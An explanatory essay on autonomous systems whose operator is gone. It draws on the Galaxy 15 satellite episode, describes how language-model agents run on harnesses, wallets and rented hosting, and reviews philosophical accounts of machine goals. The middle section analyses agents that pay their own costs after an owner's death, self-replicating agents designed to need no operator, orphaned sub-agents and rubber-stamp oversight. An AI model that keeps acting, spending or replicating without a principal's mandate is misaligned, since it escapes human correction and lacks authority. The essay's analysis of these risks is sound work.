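# Autonomous Systems Without Their Human Operator: Goals, Authority and Limits

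## What does it mean for a machine's operator to be gone?

Many machines act without a person at the controls. A thermostat runs the heating overnight, a satellite keeps its antennas pointed at the Earth between commands, and a trading program buys and sells while its owner sleeps. Each normally has an operator, the person or organisation that directs it day to day and can correct or stop it. A system is unattended while no operator is directing or watching it, whether for an hour or permanently. It is ownerless if no responsible person exists any more, or if nobody can find one.

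The machinery may run in exactly the same way in both conditions, but the difference matters to people who may want to stop the system, take it over or claim compensation for what it has done, because they have to know whom to ask. Spacecraft engineers must routinely plan for lost contact. The problem now extends well beyond spacecraft because some software can hold money and rent the computers it runs on.

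### Galaxy 15

On 5 April 2010 the satellite company Intelsat lost command of Galaxy 15, which relayed television channels to North America. The US Geological Survey's *Space Weather Events of April 5, 2010 and the Galaxy 15 satellite* gives the time of the failure as 09:48 Universal Time. Intelsat sent between 150,000 and 200,000 commands to move the satellite or switch off its transmitters, and none took effect. Engineers then tried a stronger signal, hoping to overload the power system and force a shutdown, but that also failed, according to The Space Review's *Dealing with Galaxy 15* (2010).

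Most of the spacecraft still worked. It rebroadcast the signals that reached it and kept its antennas pointed at the Earth and its solar panels at the Sun. But Intelsat could no longer hold it in its assigned place, so it drifted east along the geostationary arc, the ring above the equator where satellites keep pace with the Earth's rotation. Its transmissions could drown out those of the satellites it passed. Intelsat and rival companies rerouted their signals during 15 close passes. There was little disruption, and Intelsat put the cost at under $1 million.

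Engineers expected the episode to end by itself. A satellite of this kind steadies itself with spinning reaction wheels, which gradually absorb momentum until they can take no more. The satellite then loses its aim, the panels lose the Sun, the batteries drain and the electronics restart. Clark (2010) reported in *Engineers back in contact with Galaxy 15* that Intelsat had first expected this in August. It took until December, partly because time in the Earth's shadow slowed the process, according to Physics Today's *Runaway satellite poses threat to other satellites' broadcasting ability* (2010). Intelsat's *Galaxy 15 Status Update* dated the drained battery and the restart to 23 December, 262 days after the failure, and the satellite began accepting commands soon afterwards. Clark (2011), in *Build-up of static electricity turned satellite into zombie*, dated the reset to 17 December, which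 may be the day the satellite lost its aim.

The cause took longer to settle. In January 2011 Intelsat blamed a discharge of static electricity that had disrupted the on-board software, and its head of satellite operations, Tobias Nassif, told reporters that the company had ruled out any influence from the Sun, as SpaceNews reported. Next TV's *Intelsat Regains Control Of Galaxy 15 'Zombie' Satellite* (2011) reports a more cautious statement from Nassif, that nobody had established a direct link to a solar flare. *Space weather conditions during the Galaxy 15 spacecraft anomaly* (Loto'aniu, Singer and colleagues, 2016) used satellite measurements from that night and found that a disturbance in the Earth's magnetic field had driven energetic particles towards Galaxy 15, probably exposing it to the worst local conditions since its launch. The particles most likely built up the charge, and the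 discharge reportedly locked up a chip in the communications unit. Intelsat and the later study agree on the static discharge, but given the study's measurements, Intelsat probably went too far when it first ruled out the Sun's influence.

Intelsat then loaded new software that switches off the communications payload after 21 days without commands. In August 2022, the company lost control of the satellite again. Data Center Dynamics' *Intelsat loses control of broadcast satellite after geomagnetic storm* (2022) quotes a regulatory filing in which Intelsat warned that the payload would shut off if no command arrived by 31 August. The payload shut off that day, according to Seradata's *Galaxy 15 payload shuts itself down* (2022).

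### Developer, owner, operator, principal

Galaxy 15 carried television equipment and a navigation payload, which was part of a network that supplements GPS for aircraft. According to SpaceNews, four organisations were involved. Orbital Sciences, the developer, built the satellite, and Intelsat owned it. Lockheed Martin, the payload's operator, managed the navigation payload for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). The FAA was the principal, meaning the party on whose behalf a system acts. It had neither built nor owned the satellite, but halfway through the drift it lost the navigation service over Alaska because of the satellite's fault.

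These roles apply more to a machine's functions than to the machine as a whole. Intelsat owned and flew the satellite, so it was also the operator of every function except navigation. One person is commonly the owner, operator and principal of a personal AI agent, while someone else is the developer, so that person's death leaves three of the four roles vacant.

### How a language-model agent runs

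A language model takes in text and produces more text. By itself it cannot place an order or send a payment. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government, describe what developers add to turn a model into an agent. A program called the harness passes instructions to the model, converts the text that comes back into actions, and converts the results into text again. A further layer, the scaffold, supplies tools such as web access, files and memory. The harness repeats a cycle of planning, acting and observing until the task is done. ("Planning" here means only that the model's output would count as planning if a person had produced it.)

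The agent also needs credentials, the digital keys or tokens that let it use an account, a service or money. It needs hosting too, which means a computer, usually rented, to run the harness, and paid access to the model if the model runs elsewhere.

Suppose an agent trades cryptocurrency for a private investor. Its instructions are to grow the balance, pay the hosting bill first and send any surplus to the investor's account on Fridays. The money is in a cryptographic wallet that anyone with its secret key can spend from, and the harness holds a copy of that key. In one turn of the cycle, the harness sends the model the instructions, the recent trades and the current prices. The model returns an order to sell, written as text. The harness signs the order with the key and submits it, the exchange reports the sale, and the harness records the report and starts the next turn. Once a month, one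 of these actions is a payment to the hosting company.

Then the investor dies, and nobody else knows about the wallet. The next cycle runs exactly like the last. Nothing in the cycle requires a living person unless a designer has built in that requirement, for instance by making the harness wait for approval before large trades. Reid and colleagues draw the human overseer as a separate box with an arrow into the system, and the loop is complete with or without that box.

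How long the agent lasts depends on money. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, distinguish an agent whose sponsor supplies its accounts, computing and funds (their Level 1) from one that controls its own funds and covers its own costs (Level 2). Over a chosen period, say a week, the second kind must satisfy

$$\text{expected revenue} \geq M + T + H + F + W$$

The right-hand side adds up the agent's running costs: $M$ for the model, $T$ for outside tools, $H$ for rented computing and storage, $F$ for transaction fees and $W$ for the money wasted on failed attempts.

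In April 2026 Qu and colleagues found little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. They cite one agent that published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and a model that costs about a dollar an hour to run, or $168 a week. The two figures come from different systems, and a week's income from blogging is weak evidence of what an agent could earn from a year of trading. Still, an agent doesn't need to earn much to cover its costs, and it can outlast its owner even if it earns less than it spends. With $5,000 in the wallet and a loss of $50 a week, the investor's agent would run for almost two years.

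A Level 2 agent is still vulnerable because it depends on a particular host, which can shut it down however much money it has. But all the hosting company can see is a customer who pays on time.

Parts of this already exist. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026), a speculative design work about agents whose owners have died, cites Spore.fun, a project launched in 2024. Its language-model agents hold their own wallets, issue digital tokens to fund their running costs and create successor agents.

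### Kinds of absence

An operator directs, monitors and corrects a machine, usually pays its running costs, and often answers for any harm it causes. Which of these functions stop depends on why the operator is gone.

Galaxy 15 is an example of loss of contact alone. Intelsat remained solvent and its staff were alive and attentive throughout, but they had no working link to the satellite. They could still track it from outside and warn other companies.

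An inattentive operator has a working link to the system but doesn't use it. Reid and colleagues describe "oversight saturation", in which agents do more than their human reviewers can follow. Reviewers come to trust the system too readily, or approve one request after another without reading them. Such a system still has approval records, so it looks supervised on paper. An operator can also forget parts of the system. For example, someone shuts down an agent, but the sub-agents it started keep running unnoticed.

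Death and lost keys are often grouped together because both leave a wallet that nobody can open. But an owner who has lost the key can still watch the agent's transactions on a public blockchain, a shared ledger that many independent computers maintain, and answer for them. A dead owner can do neither, and the heirs may have a will and a court order but no way to reach the agent.

An organisation can be gone even when all its members are alive and well. Hu and Fangting give the example of a decentralised autonomous organisation, a group that governs shared assets by online vote. If too few members take part for a vote to be valid, nobody can change the agent's instructions.

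Some designers leave the operator out from the start. Sigil, the creator of the 2026 software project *Automaton*, defines an automaton as a self-improving, self-replicating agent that requires no human operator, and adds that it stops existing if it cannot pay. In the *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), a speculative design, a person signs an "agentic will" while alive, and the agent starts only after witnesses have verified the death. Reid and colleagues distinguish agents like these, which lack an accountable principal by design, from agents that lose one by circumstance.

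| Absence | Direction and correction | Monitoring | Payment | Someone to answer for harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out of contact | Stop until the link returns | From outside only | Continues | Yes |
| Inattentive | Available but unused | Lapses | Continues | Yes |
| Keys lost | End | Can continue | From funds the system can reach | Yes |
| Dead | End unless an heir gains access | Ends unless an heir takes over | From funds the system can reach | Perhaps the estate |
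| Organisation dissolved | End | Former members may watch | Until the funds run out | Unclear |
| Absent by design | Only what the designer fixed beforehand | None planned | From earnings or a starting fund | In dispute |

In every row the system can keep running. Hu and Fangting write that "the wallet still pays, the loop still runs", but they doubt that the agent stays the same, because providers replace old models, the agent's memory fills with new material, and markets reward some habits over others. Their evidence is thin. Agents on Spore.fun diverged in outlook after exposure to social media, but this shows drift among agents in general, not among agents whose owners have died. The mechanism is still plausible, and nobody would notice the drift in an unmonitored agent.

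### Standing

The standing of such a system involves three questions, which are what it is, whose authority it acts under, and what it may do. People confuse these questions, but answering one may not answer the others. In August 2022, it was clear what the satellite Galaxy 15 was and who owned it. Intelsat still had to ask the US communications regulator for permission to operate it outside its assigned position, even though the company had no way to keep it in that position.

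The trading agent's authority is the first thing to become doubtful. The investor's instruction is still in the harness, but the only person who could withdraw it is dead. The credentials still open the same accounts, so the agent can do everything it could before, but it is unclear whether it is still allowed to. Reid and colleagues distinguish an agent's action space, which is everything it can reach with its tools and permissions, from authorisation, which is the practice of ensuring that it acts with a mandate from a principal. Ownership and liability are matters for the law, and proof that the agent has goals of its own would not give it any right to spend the estate's money.

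What a system is depends partly on how it behaves, which is easier to see in a simple machine. For example, a solar-powered robot might fill its tank at a spring, empty it into a cistern at a camp and go back for more. After the campers leave for good, the robot keeps making the trip. Its policy is the rule, written or learned, that maps what it observes to what it does.

Suppose the robot's policy is a timetable and a fixed route, and it opens its valve on arrival even when the cistern is overflowing. With the campers gone, this is residual programming, a routine that keeps running after its purpose has lapsed and does not adjust to whether it achieves anything. If instead the robot measures the water level, skips the trip when the cistern is full and goes around a fallen tree blocking the track, its behaviour is goal-directed. It changes with circumstances in ways that keep producing a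 particular outcome.

Galaxy 15 had something of both. Its repeaters kept retransmitting whatever reached them after Intelsat had moved its customers to another satellite, while its pointing system kept correcting its aim. Physics Today described the satellite as having "taken advantage of time spent in Earth's shadow", which suggests intention, but the shadow had only slowed the build-up of momentum in the wheels. The second robot is harder to classify. It adjusts to everything except the absence of anyone to drink the water. Whether its goal was a full cistern or people with enough to drink depends on what counts as a goal.

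## What makes a machine's behaviour goal-directed?

Whether the water robot aims at a full cistern or at people with enough to drink depends on what it takes for any behaviour to have an aim. The American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry was already discussing thermostats in 1917, according to *Organisms as Agents* (Nahas, 2025), a study of ideas about purpose in living things. The question became an engineering one during the Second World War, when the mathematician Norbert Wiener and the engineer Julian Bigelow were working on anti-aircraft guns, which have to fire at where an aircraft is about to be. With the physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth, they wrote a short paper whose definition of purpose could apply to both a torpedo and a cat. The paper became a founding text of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

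### Purpose as the correction of error

In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) consider only a thing's inputs and outputs, not what it is made of. They call behaviour active if the thing itself supplies the energy, as a powered torpedo does and a thrown stone does not. Active behaviour is purposeful if it "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal". A goal is a final condition in which the thing stands in a definite relation, in time or space, to another object or event, such as a torpedo's contact with a ship.

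"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) defines purposeful behaviour as behaviour that "may be interpreted as directed to the attainment of a goal", and admits that "may be interpreted" is vague. Negative feedback gives the definition its content: the gap between the present state and the goal controls what the machine does next. A clock runs in an orderly way and people use it for a purpose, but it has no such feedback and moves towards no final condition. A gun fires just as well at random as at a target, whereas a torpedo with a target-seeking mechanism is "intrinsically purposeful".

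The paper mentions the torpedo in only one sentence and works through a machine that chases a moving light, but the steps are the same. Suppose the torpedo has a microphone on each side and steers by the noise of a ship's propellers. When the ship is off to the left, the left microphone picks up more noise than the right, and the difference measures the error. The steering gear turns the rudder left, and turns it further when the difference is larger. As the torpedo turns towards the ship, the difference shrinks, and when it reaches zero the rudder is straight. If the ship then turns away, the difference reappears and the rudder moves again.

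Feedback can also go wrong, and the arithmetic is simple. If the torpedo is $e_n$ degrees off course and each correction turns it by $k$ times the error, the error after the correction is

$$e_{n+1} = (1-k)\,e_n$$

With $k = 0.5$, an error of 10 degrees falls to 5 and then to 2.5. With $k = 2.5$, the torpedo swings 15 degrees past the target, then 22.5 degrees past it on the other side, and never settles. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed the same growing swings in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. Such a patient's hand shakes more and more as it brings a glass of water to the mouth. This comparison between machines and animals led them to suggest that the main job of the cerebellum is to control the feedback behind voluntary movement.

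The philosopher Richard Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, objected that the 1943 definition was far too broad. By that definition, a roulette wheel weighted to always stop at one number has a purpose, and so does a clock that happens to break down at midnight on 1 January, because each has reached a final condition in a definite relation to something else. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of a lifeless thing without tacitly referring to human purposes.

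The three had left themselves open to this by being inconsistent about feedback. They make it a condition of all purposeful behaviour in one place, but elsewhere they allow for purposeful behaviour without it. Their examples include a frog's strike at a fly, which is too quick to correct, and the movement of a machine set to hit a light it cannot detect.

In their reply, Rosenblueth and Wiener complained that Taylor objected to almost everything in the paper. According to Nahas, they also conceded that the weighted roulette wheel and the compass needle were passive but purposeful. They insisted only that an observer should be able to recognise purpose from the act, without speculating about what is inside. That concession seems mistaken, since a definition that includes compass needles cannot distinguish a machine pursuing a goal from one merely coming to rest. They would have done better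 to require feedback, which excludes the broken clock because nothing brings its hands back after they are moved. The weighted wheel is harder to exclude, because it may well roll back to its heavy side after a push, as if correcting an error, even though nobody would say that it is trying to do anything.

### Persistence and plasticity

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, looked for signs of goal-directedness that would apply to animals, organs and machines, and settled on persistence and plasticity. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, defines both precisely. A system is plastic with respect to an outcome if it can reach that outcome from different starting positions or by different causal paths. It is persistent if it stays on course by compensating for disturbances within a certain range. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome if the system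 had not compensated. A thermostat, for example, can compensate for some heat loss, but it cannot keep a house at 20 degrees with the roof off.

By Nagel's marks, behaviour is goal-directed if it tends towards the same end from different starting points and continues towards it after a disturbance. A hunting falcon easily meets both conditions. It makes for its prey from anywhere in a field, and changes its flight if the prey bolts or a tree is in the way. A thermostat meets them on a smaller scale. It brings a room to 20 degrees from 12 or from 17, and runs the heating for longer if someone opens a window. The problem is that a pendulum meets them too. It comes to rest at the bottom of its arc whichever side it starts from, and comes back if a gust of wind pushes it away. Nagel's marks therefore count a pendulum as goal-directed, along with a marble in a bowl.

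Nagel saw that a test is useless if almost everything passes it, so he also required that whatever pushes a system off course be independent of whatever brings it back. A pendulum fails this condition because the law of gravity fixes the pull back for any given displacement. The condition is met by a steam engine with a governor, a pair of spinning arms that spread as the engine speeds up and so close the steam valve. Engine speed and arm position are linked only by the way someone has put the parts together. If the governor were disconnected, any engine speed would be compatible with any position of the arms.

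The philosopher Mark Bedau, in *Goal-directed systems and the good*, criticises Nagel's condition that the correction be independent of the disturbance. In any goal-directed system that is working properly, the correction does depend on the disturbance. Nagel therefore had to make an exception for dependence that the system itself brings about. But with this exception, a marble in a bowl also meets the condition, because the bowl brings about the dependence. If the bowl is smashed, the marble no longer returns. Bedau also argues that making a pendulum more complicated does not make it goal-directed. He hangs it from a rubber band that stretches with the temperature, and puts a magnet under a steel bob so that two forces pull it back instead of one. In his final version, a distant waterfall powers the magnet and the traffic on the Golden Gate Bridge sets the length of the band.

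Bedau concludes that goal-directed behaviour must have value, which the pendulum's behaviour lacks. A woodpecker benefits from searching for grubs, and the governor is useful to the people who run the engine, but nothing need be better off because a marble lies at the bottom of a bowl. If a creature used a marble in a bowl as its organ of balance, the marble would be part of a goal-directed system, even though it would roll exactly as before. But this account makes having a goal depend on who benefits, and a heat-seeking missile keeps homing even if the war is over and a hit would do nobody any good.

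A simpler way to exclude the pendulum is to consider what controls its energy supply. Rosenblueth and colleagues at first counted only active behaviour as purposeful, and a pendulum is passive because all the energy in its swing back came from the push. In a thermostat, the thermometer reading controls energy from another source, the gas or electricity supply. Bedau's magnet also draws on an outside supply, but the current is the same wherever the bob is, so no error controls it. We could therefore require a goal-directed system to be persistent and plastic, and to have an energy supply that the error controls. The torpedo, the thermostat and the falcon all meet this definition, and none of Bedau's pendulums does. The test works well enough for telling one machine from another, though someone may yet find a counterexample, and Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, judges that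 attempts to define goals by behaviour have arguably failed.

### Looking for what is not there

People and animals often look for things that do not exist, and the 1943 definition has trouble explaining this. Under that definition, the goal is a relation to another object, and signals from the goal guide the behaviour. An object that does not exist sends out no signals, so it cannot steer the search. Nahas notes that Perry described such a search in 1918, in which someone hunts for a pin where there may be none. Okasha gives the example of a salmon whose home stream has dried up.

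Israel Scheffler, a philosopher who pressed this objection from 1959 onwards, extended it with an example that Tugby takes up. A cat crouches at a mousehole and nothing comes out. It is hard to say what makes this a hunt for a mouse rather than a bird or a bowl of cream, because the cat's posture is the same in each case and it catches nothing that would show which it was after.

The usual fix is to ask what the system would do in other circumstances. If a mouse came out the cat would chase it, so the mouse is its goal. Tugby shows how hard it is to make this precise. A cat can be hunting a mouse even if, at the moment the mouse appeared, its owner would offer it salmon and it would forget the mouse. A bird of prey that means to kill its victims but regularly wounds them instead behaves, in actual and possible hunts alike, as if wounding were its goal. The fix also fails to rule out the cream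 as the cat's goal, since the cat would go for that too. One can add the proviso that nothing gets in the way, but a full list of obstacles would never end. And if an obstacle is just whatever stops the cat from catching the mouse, it is trivially true that the cat would catch the mouse if there were no obstacles.

Tugby thinks such definitions are unlikely to succeed. He suggests that goal-directedness may be a basic property of certain systems, as some philosophers think fragility is a basic property of glass. On this view, facts about what the cat would do follow from its goal, not the other way round. That may be right, but it is little help to someone who has only an unfamiliar machine's behaviour to go on.

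For simple machines, a more modest answer is enough. A torpedo in an empty sea has nothing to chase, but it would turn towards a ship's propellers if its microphones picked any up. It would also turn towards a decoy that made the same noise. We should say that its goal is the noise rather than the ship, because only the noise affects the rudder. Unlike the cat, which presumably has something in its head that makes the mouse its quarry, the torpedo has a goal no more specific than what it can detect.

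### Goals as a way of predicting

The American philosopher Daniel Dennett explained goals in terms of how an observer predicts behaviour. One can predict what a chess computer will do from the physics of its circuits, or from its design, meaning what each part of the program is supposed to do. Its opponents usually assume instead that it wants to win and knows the rules, and work out what such a player would do. Dennett called this the intentional stance. On his view, a system has goals if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour better than the alternatives do. As Okasha explains, there is then no sharp line between really having goals and behaving as if one had them. This view also covers searches for things that are not there. If someone looks for a pin in a room that has none, an observer who allows for the person's false belief will predict the search correctly.

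But whether attributing a goal to a machine gives the best predictions depends on who is predicting. An engineer with the source code can predict the water robot from a handful of rules, while a hiker who meets it on the track will predict it best by supposing that it wants to fill the cistern. If the robot has a goal only relative to an observer, the goal hardly seems to be a fact about the robot. Dennett's answer was that the pattern is there whoever looks. Someone who could calculate the path of every particle in a stockbroker's body would foresee the order to buy some shares, but would miss the fact that a telephone call or a letter would have led to the same purchase. This answer works well for systems that can reach the same result by many routes. It is weaker for a machine with three rules, because that short list describes its behaviour completely.

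The Portia spider, which Okasha also discusses, shows the risk of taking the stance too readily. It reaches its prey by detours, appears to scan the ground before it sets off, and loses sight of the prey on the way, which looks much like planning. Experiments showed that it follows a rule of thumb about horizontal lines in its field of view. Someone who credited it with a plan would have predicted many of its moves correctly but misunderstood how it made them. A follower of Dennett can reply that the rule of thumb is the better explanation by Dennett's own standard, because it should also predict what the spider does where the lines are misleading. The reply is fair, but it means that the reliability of a judgement about a system's goals depends on the range of situations in which someone has observed the system.

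### Goals inside the system

Others hold that a system has a real goal only if something inside it represents a future state, and the system compares this with the present state and uses the comparison to guide what it does. Okasha regards this as the most promising account for anyone who thinks that goals are objective. It easily handles the salmon, which could represent its home stream even if the stream has dried up. It also explains how someone who takes up a project, drops it and starts another can have an aim each time without being persistent.

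A stricter definition of goal-directed behaviour also requires choice. Perry thought the terms "means" and "ends" properly apply only where an animal learns by trying various actions and keeping those that work. Something in the animal must then keep it trying and determine what counts as success. Experimenters ask a similar question when they check whether a rat still presses a lever for food it no longer values.

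Deciding when one thing represents another is difficult. Tugby doubts that simple systems can literally represent anything, and it is hard to identify what in a tadpole represents the frog. A strict definition of representation would exclude tadpoles and thermostats, which were among the examples the theories set out to explain. The 20 on a thermostat's dial would represent a warm room under a loose definition, but the account would then add little to an explanation based on feedback.

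The best reply is that representing something does not require consciousness. Cognitive scientists routinely explain behaviour by internal representations that the person is unaware of, and Okasha thinks the notion is reasonably sound. A stored state is also more plausibly a goal if the system can use it in new situations and choose between different means. The setting on the dial only helps switch the boiler on and off.

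Nagel objected to a related view, on which an inner program determines the goal. He argued that nobody can observe the program, so judgements about goals must rest on something else. Okasha answers that this confuses how people find out about a goal with what having one consists in. The objection is weaker for machines anyway, because an engineer can often look inside them. The trading agent's harness contains a plain-English instruction to grow the balance. Those words represent an outcome, but to find out whether they steer the agent's choices, one would have to change the words or the circumstances and observe what the agent does.

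### Galaxy 15 and the water robot

Applied to the two machines, the accounts agree about the easy cases and divide over the sensors and stored settings.

| Account | Galaxy 15's repeaters | Galaxy 15's pointing system | Robot on a timetable | Robot that measures the water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative feedback | No | Yes | No, unless purpose without feedback counts | Yes |
| Persistence and plasticity | No | Yes, within limits | No | Yes |
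| Intentional stance | No | Barely, since engineering predicts it better | No, since the timetable predicts it better | Yes for a hiker, doubtful for its engineer |
| Represented goal | No | Only if a stored direction counts | No | Only if a stored water level counts |

The repeaters corrected nothing. The pointing system did correct its aim, but nobody could have predicted when the satellite would stop facing the Earth by supposing that it wanted to face it. To predict that, the engineers had to know about its reaction wheels. Nothing on board steered the drift east, although it would have looked like a journey on a chart. The Earth's gravity is slightly uneven, so uncontrolled satellites in that ring move towards one of two stable longitudes and swing back and forth around it, much like the marble in the bowl.

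If the campers had moved a mile up the valley instead of going home, the robot would still have filled the old cistern. Its behaviour does not depend on whether anyone is drinking, so its goal cannot be to give people enough to drink, even if it was built for that reason. Okasha describes a parallel in plankton that rise and sink during the day and so keep the light around them roughly constant. They respond mainly to light, but the advantage probably lies in something that goes with it, such as avoiding predators. Even a full cistern may not strictly be the robot's goal. If its gauge jams at "full", the robot stops making trips even when the cistern is empty, so it is pursuing a gauge reading.

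Bedau's account is the only one on which the campers' departure could matter in itself. Once they left, a full cistern would do no good unless local deer drank from it. The robot would therefore stop being goal-directed that day, even though it ran exactly as before. This looks even odder in the case of Galaxy 15, which kept its panels on the Sun and its batteries charged, delaying the restart that Intelsat was waiting for. It is hard to believe that the satellite's pointing system lost its goal because its success had become a nuisance.

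None of the other accounts mentions an operator, and theorists in Nagel's tradition do not think the designer's intentions settle whether a system is goal-directed. Tugby points out that, on their view, a system that came about by accident could be goal-directed, and a weapon could be organised to kill people its designer never meant to harm. So the operator's absence alone cannot stop a machine from being goal-directed, and if the robot that measures the water was goal-directed before the campers left, it was still goal-directed afterwards.

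A machine that is still running may have no goal, like the robot on a timetable, which never had one. A machine that does have a goal may have it only because somebody designed or used it for that purpose, and having a goal does not give it the authority to continue.

The operator's absence also matters where the operator was part of the mechanism. Galaxy 15 used to stay in its assigned position because people in Intelsat's control room compared its actual position with the assigned one and sent commands to correct the difference. When the link failed, this feedback loop broke. The satellite still pointed accurately at the Earth, but it no longer had any tendency to stay in its assigned position.

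## Does a goal set by a human survive that human's absence?

Nagel and his followers could describe a machine's goal without mentioning the people who built it. Many philosophers of mind think this leaves out the main fact about such a goal, which is that it really belongs to somebody else. If they are right, it matters what happens to the machine's goal when that person dies.

The argument depends on intentionality, the philosophers' word for being about something. A belief can be about Paris, and a wish can be about a two-ton diamond that does not exist, but an iceberg is not about anything. Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, use an encyclopedia to explain the usual distinction between derived and original intentionality. The encyclopedia contains information about thousands of things, but only because people wrote it for other people to use. If someone puts it into a computer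 that answers typed questions, users may feel that they are talking to a person, but the computer is still a tool. Its only goal, answering correctly, is derived, because it has that goal only through a person designing it or using it for that end. A chess computer's goal of beating its opponent is derived too. People's own beliefs and wishes are supposed to have original intentionality, which they do not get from anyone else.

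The best-known argument for this doctrine comes from the American philosopher John Searle. In *Minds, brains, and programs* (1980), he imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and English rules for matching one shape with another. He follows the rules and passes out answers that a native speaker might have written, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argues that a computer running the same rules has nothing that he lacks, so it understands nothing either. A robot body would not help, because even if some of the symbols came from a camera and others drove the legs, the man in the room would not know this. He concludes that whatever intentionality computers appear to have is "solely in the minds" of their programmers and users.

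Critics replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorise the rules and still not understand a word. That does not quite settle the matter, since much goes on in people's heads that they do not understand. Searle also allowed that a man-made machine could have goals of its own if it had the same causal powers as a brain, and denied only that running a program could be enough.

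*Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) extends the distinction to language models by comparing them with a thermometer, whose reading is about the temperature only because designers and users interpret it that way. If the comparison is right, the trading agent's goal of growing the balance was always the investor's.

### Wanting now and having wanted once

The effect of the investor's death then depends on what a derived goal requires. On the current-want view, somebody must want the result now, so the agent's goal ends when the investor dies. On the past-want view, it is enough that somebody once wanted the result, so the goal continues.

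A shopping list in a dead man's coat shows why both yes and no are tempting answers. The word "milk" on the list still refers to milk, because English speakers still use the word that way. But nobody wants the milk any more, and it would be odd to say the list still aims at getting some.

Searle's later work supports both views. In the chapter "The Building Blocks of Social Reality", Searle (1995) says that an object is a screwdriver only because people use it as one, regard it as one or made it to be one. Using and regarding require living people, but a screwdriver whose maker died a century ago was still made to be a screwdriver. Later in the chapter, Searle writes that practical functions generally need "continuous intentionality" from users. Bathtubs and coins need people to keep using them, whereas a heart works even when nobody is paying attention to it.

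On the current-want view, the agent's goal need not vanish when the investor falls asleep, because people go on wanting things in their sleep. A sleeping parent still wants the children to do well. But suppose the investor has lost the key to the wallet and comes to think that trading cryptocurrency is wrong. On the current-want view, the agent no longer has a goal, even though its owner is alive and watching it trade. On the past-want view, it still has the goal of growing the balance, which its owner now opposes. The past-want description is more useful to anyone who has to deal with the agent, because it predicts what the agent will do next.

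But it is not obvious whose past want should count. Kroes (2003), in *Screwdriver Philosophy*, points out that a coin can turn a screw without being a screwdriver, and that Searle never explains the difference between what a thing is for and what else it can be used to do. One could answer that the designer meant it to be a coin, but Kroes asks why a designer's intentions should outrank those of the users or producers. The trading agent has both a developer, who wrote the harness to carry out whatever a customer typed in, and an investor, who typed in the instruction. If the developer's wants fix the goal, the investor's death does not change it, but then the goal was never specifically to grow the investor's balance.

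### A vending machine in Panama

Dennett (1988), in *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, thinks that no hidden fact could settle disputes of this kind. He begins with an American drinks machine that accepts US quarters. When a quarter drops in, the coin tester goes into a state, Q, that amounts to "this is a quarter". Certain worthless discs also put it into Q, and those cases count as mistakes, though nothing in the mechanism makes them mistakes. The tester responds to physical features such as weight, thickness and diameter, which a good enough disc shares with a quarter. Only the purposes of the designers, owners and users make the device a detector of quarters rather than a detector of quarters and good fakes.

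Now someone moves the machine to Panama. Between 1966 and 1984, American mints struck Panama's quarter-balboas from the same stock as US quarters, and standard vending machines could not distinguish them. The tester enters the same physical state as before, but its job is now to accept balboas, so a US quarter counts as a fake.

For Dennett, the meaning of the machine's first acceptance of a balboa depends on how the machine got to Panama. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it because it could recognise balboas, the first acceptance is already correct, even if a counter inside still shows ten years of American coins. If the machine reached Panama by mistake, the first acceptance means nothing, but later ones acquire a meaning once somebody notices that the machine is useful and puts it to work.

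The machine that arrives by mistake is the closest to an ownerless system, since for a while nobody there has a purpose for it. Dennett does not explain why the American purpose should lapse on the journey. A defender of the past-want view could say that the tester is still a quarter detector and has wrongly accepted its first balboa as a quarter. Either way, whether it is still a quarter detector depends on facts outside the machine, so an engineer could not find out by taking it apart.

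In *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, a reply to critics, Dennett (1993) explains that he chose a very simple device so that nobody would dispute the verdict. He challenges his opponents to say what a more elaborate system has that would change it. The computer scientist John McCarthy (1986) had already suggested an answer in a letter to Dennett, where he compares interpreting behaviour to solving a cryptogram. A coded message much longer than its key almost never has two sensible solutions, and McCarthy argues that a reasonably elaborate robot will likewise have only one interpretation, though a minor detail may sometimes stay open.

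Thousands of trades would rule out that the trading agent is trying to lose money or run a charity, but they would not reveal whether its goal is to grow the balance or to grow it for the investor's benefit, because both goals lead to the same trades. The difference hardly matters for predicting the agent's market orders, but it becomes important when the investor dies, because only the second goal depends on the investor.

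### Four hundred years without instructions

Dennett's other thought experiment has a much cleverer machine. Suppose you want to see the 25th century, and the only way is to hibernate in a capsule until 2401. The capsule needs power and protection for over 400 years, and you cannot count on your descendants to look after it. A fixed installation would be simpler, but it could not move if someone wanted to build a motorway through it. So you put the capsule inside a giant robot that can look for energy and move away from danger. You will be unconscious, so the robot has to make its own plans. Other people may have had the same idea, so it also has to work out when to compete with their robots and when to cooperate.

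A robot built to protect you would adopt lesser goals to serve that main one. Some might take a century to achieve, and some might be bad ideas. Another robot might even persuade it to give up protecting you for some other mission. Yet according to the doctrine of derived intentionality, the robot never really plans or decides anything, and whatever goals it has are borrowed from you.

This robot is unattended, but its principal is alive. If the capsule instead failed in 2200, the sleeper would die, and a robot with no sensor to detect the death would go on finding fuel and avoiding floods until 2401. On the current-want view, its goal would have ended in 2200 even though its behaviour did not change. The past-want view implies that it kept the same goal and failed at it for the next two centuries.

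Dennett uses the robot to make an argument about people. The biologist Richard Dawkins described living things as survival machines for their genes. Genes cannot look ahead or react quickly, but natural selection has produced bodies with brains that can, much as the sleeper builds a robot to act while the sleeper cannot. If the robot has only derived goals, however clever it is, then people's goals must also be derived, from natural selection, a process that has no foresight and represents nothing. Dennett accepts this conclusion and writes that a shopping list in the head has no more intrinsic meaning than one on paper.

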